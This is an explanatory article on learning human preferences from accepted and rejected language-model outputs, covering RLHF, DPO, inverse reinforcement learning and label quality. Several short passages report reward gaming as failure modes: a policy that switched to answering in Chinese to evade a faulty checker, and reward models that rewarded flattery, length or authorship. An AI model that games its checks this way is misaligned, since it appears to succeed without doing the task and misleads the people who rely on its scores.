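# Learning human preferences from failed and rejected language-model outputs

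## How preferences are inferred from accepted and rejected outputs

Preference learning is a family of methods for fitting a language model's behaviour to what people want. People judge the model's outputs, or automatic checks stand in for them, and a training procedure uses the judgements to change the model. The information that rejected or failed outputs give about what people want is called negative evidence. Researchers first developed the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

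### Policies, rewards and the usual training sequence

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of the whole output is the product of the drawn tokens' probabilities, so for each prompt x the model defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over outputs y. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving scores, such a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the text with that token appended as the new state.

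The standard set-up includes a reward function r(x, y), which scores outputs by how well they meet the objective. In Go, the score can come from whether the game was won or lost, but for most uses of a language model, such as writing a letter of condolence, nobody can write this function down. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it from human or automatic judgements. The reward function is correct by definition, but the reward model's estimate of it can be wrong.

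*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out a method that later work followed with variations. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text. In the supervised stage, GPT-3 learned to imitate demonstrations of good behaviour for about 13,000 prompts. For another dataset of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs to the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, and a reward model learned to predict which output in each pair the contractors had ranked higher. In the last stage, the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote outputs to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring outputs more probable. Contractors preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those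 from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The judgements behind this result were noisy. Any two of the contractors who produced the training data agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time. A policy that pursues the score of such a model without restraint will drift towards outputs that the model overrates. To limit the drift, developers add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and train the policy to maximise

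E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own outputs, and π₀ is the reference model, which is the model before the current training. The divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over those outputs. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. The penalty is β times the divergence, so an output that the policy now produces ten times as often as the reference model adds β × 2.3 to the penalty each time it appears.

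Training has since become more elaborate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised September 2026) describes recipes in which developers train about ten specialist models and then distil them into one. Much of the reinforcement learning now uses a verifier, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong, instead of a reward model built from comparisons. Developers still use comparisons for qualities that no verifier can check, such as tone.

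### The Bradley-Terry model

People find it easier to compare than to score. A rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, and still be confident about which of two answers is better. To turn such choices into a reward function, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of this work starts from the Bradley-Terry model:

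P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

For two outputs a and b to the same prompt x, the predicted probability that a is preferred is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where r is the reward. The function σ converts any number into a probability: σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is about 0.73 and σ(3) is about 0.95. Outputs with equal rewards are therefore equally likely to be preferred, and an output with a much higher reward than the other is very likely to be preferred. Training the reward model means lowering −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all the pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ is the rejected one. This loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 if it ranks the pair wrongly by one point.

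Comparisons between two outputs determine only the difference in their quality, so a rejected output may be acceptable and a preferred output may be bad. Suppose that answers scoring above 5 on some absolute scale are good enough to send to a customer. If answers a and b score 9 and 8, raters will choose a with probability σ(9 − 8) = 0.73. If they score 2 and 1, the probability is σ(2 − 1), which is also 0.73. Raters produce the same data in both cases, although b is a fine answer in the first and useless in the second.

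Adding 10 to the score of every output for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another also leaves the comparisons within each prompt unchanged. A reward model's zero point is therefore a convention, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the model as "not an absolute measurement device". Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, which makes zero the score of a typical demonstration rather than the threshold for an acceptable one.

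The Bradley-Terry model is also an idealisation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions, that preferences depend only on reward differences and that they are transitive, and finds both violated in practice. Transitivity follows from giving each output a single score, since if a scores above b and b above c, then a scores above c. But a rater who judges one pair on accuracy and the next on tone can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and no set of single scores can reproduce those preferences. Lambert still considers this widely used model a useful approximation that often works well.

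### Direct preference optimization

A reward model and a reinforcement learning stage are expensive and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) how to train the policy on the pairs themselves. Their method, DPO, minimises

L = −E[ log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ) ].

The average E now runs over a fixed dataset of triples: a prompt x, the preferred output y⁺ and the rejected output y⁻. The policy in training is π, the frozen reference model is π₀, and σ is the same function as before. Each fraction measures how much more probable an output has become since training began. β is the weight on the KL penalty, and here it sets how large a change in reward a given change in probability represents.

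The loss comes from combining the two formulas above. For any reward function, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible output, which is hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss. The policy takes over the job of the reward model, with β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as its implied score.

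At the start of DPO training, the model gives both outputs the same probabilities as the reference model does, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the preferred output's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss to 0.626. Halving the preferred output's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth also gives 0.626, because in both cases the preferred output becomes four times as likely relative to the rejected one. Like the Bradley-Terry model from which it derives, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs' rewards and does not fix their absolute levels.

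### Inverse reinforcement learning and non-identifiability

Inferring a reward from choices is an older problem than language models. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of an expert helicopter pilot whose manoeuvres were hard to express as a formula. Researchers described the flights by 24 features, inferred from the recordings how much weight the pilot gave to each, and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter. Fitting a reward model to comparisons is similar, except that the reward is inferred from raters' choices instead of flights. Sun and van der Schaar treat language-model alignment as a case of IRL, while Lambert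 observes that most researchers regard the two as separate fields because their methods differ so much.

Methods that infer preferences from accepted and rejected outputs share a difficulty now usually called non-identifiability, in which many different reward functions fit the same data. Ng and Russell called it degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which gave the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. A large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Even a reward of zero everywhere does so, because under it no behaviour is better than any other.

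A small example shows how this arises with language models. Suppose each output is described only by whether it is accurate and whether it is courteous, and every comparison in the dataset pairs an accurate, courteous answer with an inaccurate, curt one. Raters choose the accurate, courteous answer 88% of the time. One reward function gives two points for accuracy and none for courtesy, and another gives two points for courtesy and none for accuracy.

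| Output | Reward for accuracy only | Reward for courtesy only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and courteous | 2 | 2 |
| Inaccurate and curt | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate and curt | 2 | 0 |
| Inaccurate and courteous | 0 | 2 |

Both rewards put a gap of 2 between the outputs that raters saw, and σ(2) is 0.88, so both fit the data perfectly. So do all other weights that add up to 2. A million more comparisons of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not show how it is split between accuracy and courtesy. Yet the two rewards rank an accurate, curt answer and an inaccurate, courteous one in opposite orders, and a policy trained on the second reward could learn to give courteous but inaccurate answers.

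Real datasets are less tidy, but they have the same problem. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a preference label doesn't record which quality decided it, so the reward model must rely on patterns across many examples. If most preferred answers happen to be polite or detailed, training may teach the model to give more weight to those qualities even on prompts where neither matters.

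More data of the same kind may not resolve the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed both demonstrations and comparisons and found that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied a class of IRL problems in which the ambiguity persists even when the optimal behaviour is known perfectly, and showed that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments reduce it. Different data can also help in the table's example, where raters could compare the last two rows. If they choose the accurate, curt answer 88% of the time, the weight on accuracy exceeds the weight on courtesy by 2. Since the two weights also add up to 2, the weight on accuracy must be 2 and the weight on courtesy 0.

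Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the reward function often need not be identified uniquely, because all the plausible candidates may lead to the same outcome. For example, adding the same constant to the score of every output for a prompt does not change the best policy.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which output is best when the task is a single answer to a single prompt. Knox and colleagues proved in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that it can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. A robot that loses a point for every step until it leaves a building does best by taking the shortest way out. If two points are added to every step, it gains a point per step and does best by never leaving. A rater who compares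 clips of equal length would produce the same preferences under both rewards, since the added points cancel.

### Four meanings of failure

Researchers use the word "failure" for four different things, and what one can infer depends on which of them is in hand.

A rejected output is one that lost a comparison with another output. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this shows only that it is probably worse than the other output.

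A failed output is unacceptable in itself, regardless of the alternatives. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors also made such judgements, answering yes or no to whether an output failed to follow the instruction, made things up or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. A verifier can judge a sum or a piece of code in the same way. Lambert explains that a developer can train a reward model on these labels one output at a time, without pairs. If the developer instead pairs each right answer with a wrong one and applies the Bradley-Terry loss, the reward model learns only that the right answer should score higher, not whether either answer is acceptable in itself.

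In robotics, a failure is usually a failed demonstration, in which a person or robot attempts a task and does not succeed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) introduced the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to learn from both failed and successful demonstrations. Each demonstration is a sequence of actions in a physical or simulated world, and someone has labelled the attempt as a whole.

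*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) uses "failure" mainly for a pair of outputs that a reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The reward model has failed in these cases, but both outputs may be excellent.

These categories can overlap in a single comparison. Suppose two answers to an arithmetic problem are both wrong, and a rater prefers the one with the clearer working. Both answers are then failed outputs, though only one was rejected. If the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, the pair is also a failure in the sense of Patel and colleagues. Correcting that ranking would improve the reward model's estimate of what the rater likes, but it would also raise the score of one wrong answer relative to the other, and nothing in the pair would show that a correct answer exists.

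## What a failure reveals that a success does not

If a rater accepts an answer that has no citations and no greeting, then neither was necessary, nor was anything else the answer lacked. If the rater rejects the same answer, the rejection shows only that at least one thing was wrong, which may be the missing citations, the missing greeting, or both.

Shiarlis and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they designed their algorithm for learning from failed demonstrations. A robot should imitate a successful demonstration even if it was not quite optimal. A failed demonstration may be wrong from start to finish or right except for a single feature, and the label "failed" does not distinguish the two.

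The same asymmetry appeared much earlier in medical screening. In 1943, when the United States had to test large numbers of conscripts for syphilis, Robert Dorfman proposed mixing the blood of many soldiers and testing the mixture. A negative result clears every soldier in the pool, and a positive one shows that at least one of them is infected. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the mathematics that grew out of this idea. The idea applies to language models if we treat the properties an answer lacks as the soldiers in the pool, and the properties the rater insists on as the infected soldiers. A rejection is then a positive test, which shows that the answer lacks at least one property the rater insists on.

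### An example with three properties

Answers to some prompt can be accurate, cited and polite, in any combination. A rater accepts an answer if it has every property on a list that the developer doesn't know. The list may contain any, all or none of the three properties, so there are eight possible objectives. If these are equally likely, a verdict that cuts their number from 8 to n gives log₂(8/n) bits of information, so halving the number gives one bit.

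Suppose an answer is accurate but neither cited nor polite. The rater would accept it only if their objective requires accuracy alone or nothing at all. Acceptance leaves 2 of the 8 possible objectives and gives 2 bits of information. Rejection leaves the other 6 and gives log₂(8/6), or 0.42 bits. Four of those six require citations, so the probability that the rater requires them rises only from 50% to 67%.

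Suppose an answer is accurate and polite and lacks only a citation. Four of the possible objectives include citations and four do not, so either verdict leaves four possible and gives 1 bit of information. If the rater rejects the answer, the objective must include citations.

| Properties the answer lacks | Chance of acceptance | Bits from acceptance | Bits from rejection | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
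| None | 100% | 0 | (cannot happen) | 0 |
| One | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 25% | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Three | 12.5% | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

An answer with all three properties is acceptable under all eight possible objectives, so its acceptance rules none of them out, however many such answers a developer collects. Acceptances of poorer answers do rule out some objectives, but only a rejection can prove that the rater requires anything, because a rater with no requirements would accept every answer. Shiarlis and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated navigation task. The reward function they fitted to successful attempts alone was flat around an obstacle, and it assigned the obstacle a low reward only once they added failed attempts.

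### Near misses

Rejecting an answer that lacks k properties eliminates only one objective in 2ᵏ. The most informative failures, in the table and in general, are therefore near misses, outputs that lack only one property.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay reached the same result in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) for robots that must work out which cells of a grid are forbidden. Every cell on a safe path is safe, but an unsafe path crosses at least one forbidden cell. If an unsafe path runs through five unknown cells, it rules out only the 1 in 32 possible maps where all five are safe. If it differs from a known safe path in a single cell, that cell must be forbidden, which rules out half of the possible maps.

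A developer learns more from a near miss if they know the rest of the output was acceptable. Suppose the rater actually requires accuracy and citations, but not politeness. The bare accurate answer is then a near miss because it lacks only citations, but its rejection still leaves six possible objectives because the developer can't rule out rudeness as the cause. If the rater had already accepted a rude answer that was accurate and cited, the developer would know that politeness isn't required, which leaves four objectives. The same rejection would then cut the four to two, both of which require citations. With the earlier success, the failure provides 1 bit of information instead of 0.42.

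An experiment by Chou and colleagues shows how much successes and failures can reveal together. Their grid had 25 cells, and so about 33.5 million possible maps of forbidden cells. Four demonstrators each took the shortest permitted route between two points, so any shorter route must have crossed a forbidden cell. The researchers listed these shorter routes as failures and did not need to observe any. The four successes alone narrowed the possibilities to 256 maps, and adding the failures left three. Those three maps disagreed about two cells, at least one of which was forbidden. No task in that grid had a shorter route through only one of the two cells, so there was no near miss to distinguish between the maps.

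### Rare and common failures

The figures in the table follow from a general rule. If the objective fully determines the verdict, a verdict with probability p provides −log₂ p bits of information. A failure therefore gives the developer more information than a success only when it was the less likely outcome.

If the chance of rejection was 5%, a rejection gives 4.32 bits of information and an acceptance gives 0.07, so one failure is about as informative as 58 successes. For example, the developer might have been 95% sure that citations were unnecessary, and the rater then rejected an answer that lacked only a citation. If the chance of rejection was 90%, a rejection gives 0.15 bits and an acceptance gives 3.32, so one success is about as informative as 22 failures.

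Each rare failure is valuable, but a developer has to collect many uninformative successes to find one. Aldridge and colleagues make this point about testing soldiers one at a time for a rare disease, where nearly every result is negative and each test provides little information. A yes-or-no test gives at most 1 bit on average, and it gives that much only when both results are equally likely. The average is 0.29 bits per verdict at a rejection rate of 5%, and 0.47 at 90%.

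The probability in this rule is the one a developer would assign after reading the output, which can differ greatly from the model's overall failure rate. Suppose a model gets 5% of its sums wrong. A developer who checks a wrong sum already knows that the rater will reject it, so the rejection has a probability of 1 and the developer learns nothing from it about what the rater wants. The rejection can still help teach the model arithmetic. The figure of 4.32 bits applies only to surprising failures, and some of those will be labelling mistakes, which carry no information about the objective.

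### Are failures more informative in general?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that negative judgements are inherently more informative than positive ones. On this view, an "undesirable" label decisively rules out a region of possible responses, while a "desirable" label only weakly indicates one good response. Cheng appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper's observation that one counterexample can refute a universal claim that no number of confirming cases could prove. The argument also assumes that what people reject can be broken down into a finite set of independent prohibitions, each of which can be checked separately and holds in every context.

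The claim fails in the three-property example, even though the example satisfies those assumptions. The bare accurate answer gives 2 bits of information if the rater accepts it and 0.42 if the rater rejects it. Popper's logic applies to acceptances too. "Every acceptable answer has a citation" is a universal claim, and one accepted answer without a citation refutes it.

The claim does hold for some outputs when any one of several properties is enough for acceptance. Suppose a customer will accept a reply to a complaint if it offers at least one remedy from an unknown subset of refund, replacement and voucher. There are again eight equally likely subsets, including the empty one, where no remedy is acceptable. If a reply offers a refund and a voucher and the customer rejects it, neither remedy is in the subset, which leaves two possible subsets and gives 2 bits. If the customer accepts it,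 at least one of the two is in the subset, which leaves six possible subsets and gives 0.42 bits. For the bare accurate answer, acceptance gave 2 bits and rejection gave 0.42.

When there is a single target, a failure can provide almost no information. Suppose a user is trying to remember a song, and 1,000 songs are equally likely. Rejecting one guess leaves 999 candidates and provides about 0.0014 bits of information, while accepting it identifies the song and provides about 10 bits. Whether a rejection or an acceptance is more informative depends on which objectives are possible and which output the rater sees.

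Adding a rule such as "Do not fabricate citations" to a list of prohibitions shrinks the set of permitted outputs, but a rater who only marks an answer as unacceptable has not stated a rule. Cheng's argument is appealing partly because Cheng treats a rejection as if it identified the rule that the output broke. Cheng recommends asking raters what is wrong with an answer, which would supply the missing information, and concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions.

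### Rewards consistent with imperfect behaviour

Much real behaviour is neither perfect nor a clear failure. Recent work on IRL examines which reward functions remain possible when we know that a demonstrator is imperfect and by how much. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that each of the others falls short by at most a known amount.

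In their simplest example, the optimal demonstrator takes action A and another demonstrator takes action B, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Since A is optimal, its reward must be at least as high as B's, which is true of half of all possible pairs of rewards. If the other demonstrator is known to fall short by at most 0.1, only 9.5% of all pairs remain. The other demonstrator adds no information if it acts exactly like the optimal one, or if the limit on its shortfall is so loose that every reward function satisfies it.

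Those limits are upper bounds on how bad the imperfect behaviour could have been. Like an acceptance, a tight limit shows that a difference between two demonstrators mattered little. A failure label alone gives no such limit, and any number that comes with it will be a minimum loss, not a maximum. If the loss from choosing B is at least 0.5, then 12.5% of the pairs remain, and A is clearly better in all of them.

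In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) removed the assumption that any demonstrator is optimal. They set a maximum shortfall for each demonstrator and kept only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within that limit. A new demonstrator narrows this set exactly when at least one remaining reward function implies that the new demonstrator's shortfall exceeds its limit.

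The team also tried an approximate version on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. The researchers measured how often the learned scores were higher for a correct response than for a nearly correct one, with at most one wrong call. This happened 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. A standard IRL method, which finds the reward that makes the observed actions most probable, averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from a reward function that gives every response the same score.

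A constant reward, like the zero reward that Ng and Russell described, satisfies every limit of this kind. To avoid selecting one, Kim and colleagues used a baseline policy that they knew or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators. From the remaining reward functions, they chose one that put the largest gap between the demonstrators and the baseline.

Rankings can also eliminate the zero reward. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) noted in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a single pair of demonstrations with unequal ranks is enough. A failure has to be compared with something better, because every other output might be equally bad. Brown, Goo and colleagues also trained policies on rankings of poor demonstrations, and these policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

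### Why failures need a prior

A developer cannot identify a rater's objective from rejected answers alone. In the three-property example, a rater with the strictest objective, which requires accuracy, citations and politeness, would reject any answer that lacks one of them. A developer who sees only rejections therefore cannot rule out that objective, even if the actual rater cares only about accuracy.

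A language model also has an enormous number of alternatives to choose from. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. Ruling out a million of them leaves nearly all of them, and most of those are gibberish. A training procedure that only moved the model away from its failures would not direct it towards a good answer.

Comparing failures with better outputs helps, but it may not show which of the better outputs is best. Kim and colleagues constructed a case with a good, a mediocre and a bad action. In their data, the good action beat the bad one once, and a demonstrator who nearly always chose the mediocre action beat the bad one twice. A ranking method like that of Brown and colleagues, with nonnegative rewards that had to add up to one, gave the whole reward to the mediocre action. The data included no comparison between the good action and the mediocre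 one.

The missing information has to come from a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any verdicts, about which objectives or outputs are likely to be good. Chou and colleagues assumed that neighbouring cells tend to be alike to choose among maps that fitted the paths equally well. This improved their estimates, but they could no longer guarantee that every cell they marked as forbidden was actually forbidden.

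A language model has its own prior, because even before the current training it assigns more probability to sensible text than to gibberish. Cheng uses this prior to explain how a model can improve when training only penalises wrong answers. As the probability of those answers falls, the probability of the remaining answers rises. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, a wrong answer A 50% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time. If training eliminates A and the other answers share its probability in proportion to their existing probabilities, the right answer rises to 60%.

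The result of eliminating a wrong answer depends on how good the prior was. If the model had given the right answer 1% of the time, wrong answer A 50% and wrong answer B 49%, eliminating A would raise the right answer to 2% and B to 98%.

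## Labelling outputs as failures

The calculations so far assumed that every label was correct. In practice, a developer has to decide what to ask about an output and who or what should answer, and every choice produces some wrong labels.

### Comparisons and absolute verdicts

A rater can say which of two outputs is better, or whether a single output is acceptable. Comparisons pick up finer differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model judged 7,000 pairs of outputs, both by scoring each output separately and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, and the direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. Where the separate scores tied although one output was better, the direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time.

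An output rejected in a comparison, though, is not necessarily a failed one. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven experts in fields such as Islamic ethics, theology and law rated answers from several models as great, acceptable or unacceptable. The team then paired each unacceptable answer with a satisfactory one, so every rejected output is also a failed output.

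The drawback of an absolute verdict is that its threshold varies between people and over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes in which people compared two models' answers and could also choose "both are bad". They chose "both are bad" in 17.0% of votes and called a tie in another 18.7%. The share of "both are bad" votes rose over the period. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and interface, the study attributes any remaining rise to the voters. An output that passed early in such a dataset might have failed later.

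Without a "both are bad" option, votes that reject both responses would be recorded as preferences for a bad one. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, let annotators mark both responses as invalid, but only for egregious faults. If both just have room for improvement, annotators must still choose one and explain why in a sentence or two.

Annotators need a separate "both fine" option too. Sencar and colleagues had experts compare a baseline model with one trained on the curated answers. The experts called 19.8% of the comparisons a tie between good answers and said both answers had failed in 14.4%. A single "no preference" button would have mixed the two. Developers often discard ties, but a tie is evidence that two rewards are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties are most common between closely matched models,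 and that dropping them exaggerates the differences between models.

### People, AI judges and users

Human raters can judge qualities that no program can check, but they often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed about 25% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels, and all three agreed on 39% of the items.

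Experts do not necessarily agree with each other more than other raters do. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of answers. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, about as often as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors. Researchers often report agreement as κ, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The experts' κ was 0.43 overall, 0.50 on law and 0.35 on the arts. Among the three senior experts who evaluated Sencar and colleagues' models, κ was only 0.14, even though they had led the work on the standard they were applying. All three preferred the newly trained models to the baseline overall, but they differed on individual answers and on how often to say that both answers had failed.

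A narrower question gives a more reliable label. Two evaluators in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) judged 720 outputs in English. They always agreed on whether the model had refused, but disagreed on whether the output was harmful in 4.4% of cases and on whether it was helpful in 9.6%.

When failures are rare, annotators can have high overall agreement without agreeing on any of the failures. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but κ was zero because the first annotator accepted the only item the second rejected.

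AI judges are cheap and consistent. *TaP* (2025) found that language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80%. But the models may agree because they make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

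An AI judge does better when it has a reference answer to check against. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini received a reference answer with each problem, and its labels matched human ones on 91% to 95% of outputs. In *AMULET* (2025), Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues gave GPT-4o long conversations without a reference answer. They presented each pair of answers in both orders and counted the model as correct only if it chose the human-preferred answer both times, which it did in 55.7% of cases on one test set. Random guessing would have scored 25%. Reward models built for such judgements scored between 63% and 69%.

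User reactions cost nothing to collect and come from people with a real need, but it is often unclear what a reaction refers to. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. Models trained to predict these reactions favoured long answers over clarifying questions and rewarded flattery.

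Downvotes can also be unreliable labels. Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, built preference pairs from mental health forums on Reddit. They first tried using summaries of downvoted comments as the rejected outputs, but found them unreliable because the votes often reflected engagement rather than relevance. They had GPT-4.1 write poor replies to use instead, based on 11 kinds of unhelpful support, such as dismissing the person's feelings.

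Developers can discard ambiguous reactions. The labelling instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) do not count silence, sarcasm, thanks for the effort, or moving on without comment as a clear verdict. Explicit complaints are better evidence, though still noisy. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer. Training on the feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

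### Verifiers that reject correct answers

A verifier can reject a correct answer because of how it is written, even though it applies the same rule every time. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four maths verifiers on correct answers rewritten in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was a mistake. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of them. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections.

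One of the four verifiers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers because it could not process them. A developer who recorded each missing verdict as a failure would have labelled these correct answers as wrong. The verifier also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%.

Verifiers other than rule-based checkers mostly err by accepting wrong outputs. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison on a set of maths problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Tests for computer programs also tend to be too lenient, because a faulty program can pass every test written for it. The main worry with a rule-based checker is therefore that some labelled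 failures are correct, whereas an AI judge or a set of program tests leaves many failures unlabelled.

A policy can learn to avoid a wrong rejection without improving at the task. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker rejected English answers and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

### Audits of preference datasets

Two widely used datasets contain many pairs of similar outputs. One is HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between assistant answers. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, scored its answers with an open reward model. The preferred answer scored more than 1 point above the rejected one in only about 25% of pairs, and more than 5 points above it in under 0.5%. A gap of 1 point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. In one of their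 example pairs, both answers say that hats keep people warm in winter.

These gaps are estimates, and a reward model may miss a difference that raters saw. But results from Ramnath and colleagues support the same conclusion. They used GPT-4o to assess answers in long HH-RLHF conversations, and in about a fifth of cases it rated the rejected answer as satisfying more principles of good conversation, such as relevance and clarity, than the preferred one. Most rejected outputs in HH-RLHF are therefore weak evidence of failure.

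In UltraFeedback, the other dataset, GPT-4 scored answers from 17 language models. According to *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 rated the two answers as equal in about 17% of pairs, including some where both scores were low. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that people agreed with the dataset's labels only 59% to 68% of the time. The study removed pairs from this and other datasets when an independent reward model disagreed with the label, and models trained on the remaining pairs did better on almost all benchmarks. However, along with mistaken labels, this filter may remove surprising but correct ones, which carry the most information.

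### Could a reward model learn authorship?

Sencar and colleagues' dataset of 5,386 pairs avoids weak rejections, because experts had judged every rejected answer unacceptable. Language models wrote the rejected answers. Experts wrote the accepted answer in 91.0% of the pairs, sometimes by lightly editing a model's answer.

A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. If it gave one point to any answer that read like an expert's prose and zero to all others, it would correctly rank the 91% of pairs with an expert-written answer. Guessing would get half of the remaining 9% right, for an overall accuracy of 95.5%. A policy trained on this reward could learn to write like a scholar and still get the ruling wrong.

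Reward models rely on superficial features when the labels allow it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the labels in half of the HH-RLHF pairs, so the labels carried no information about quality. The resulting reward model still tended to score longer answers higher.

Sencar and colleagues used DPO rather than training a reward model, and their results do not settle the question. Experts preferred the model trained on both the curated answers and the pairs in 28.0% of judgements, and the model trained on the curated answers alone in 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training on the curated answers had already more than doubled the length of the model's outputs, and longer answers won more often in comparisons with the baseline.

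The dataset can be used to test whether a reward model has learned authorship, because in 487 pairs the accepted answer also came from a model, so authorship gives no clue. If the reward model ranked nearly all the other pairs correctly but did little better than chance on these, it would have learned authorship. A developer can also prevent the problem by having the same author write both answers. Chandra and colleagues did this by using GPT-4.1 to write both the preferred and the rejected replies, although a reward model could then learn to spot only the 11 kinds of bad reply they told GPT-4.1 to imitate.

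### Rare failures and false alarms

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and a judge catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, it will flag 45 bad outputs and 95 good ones.

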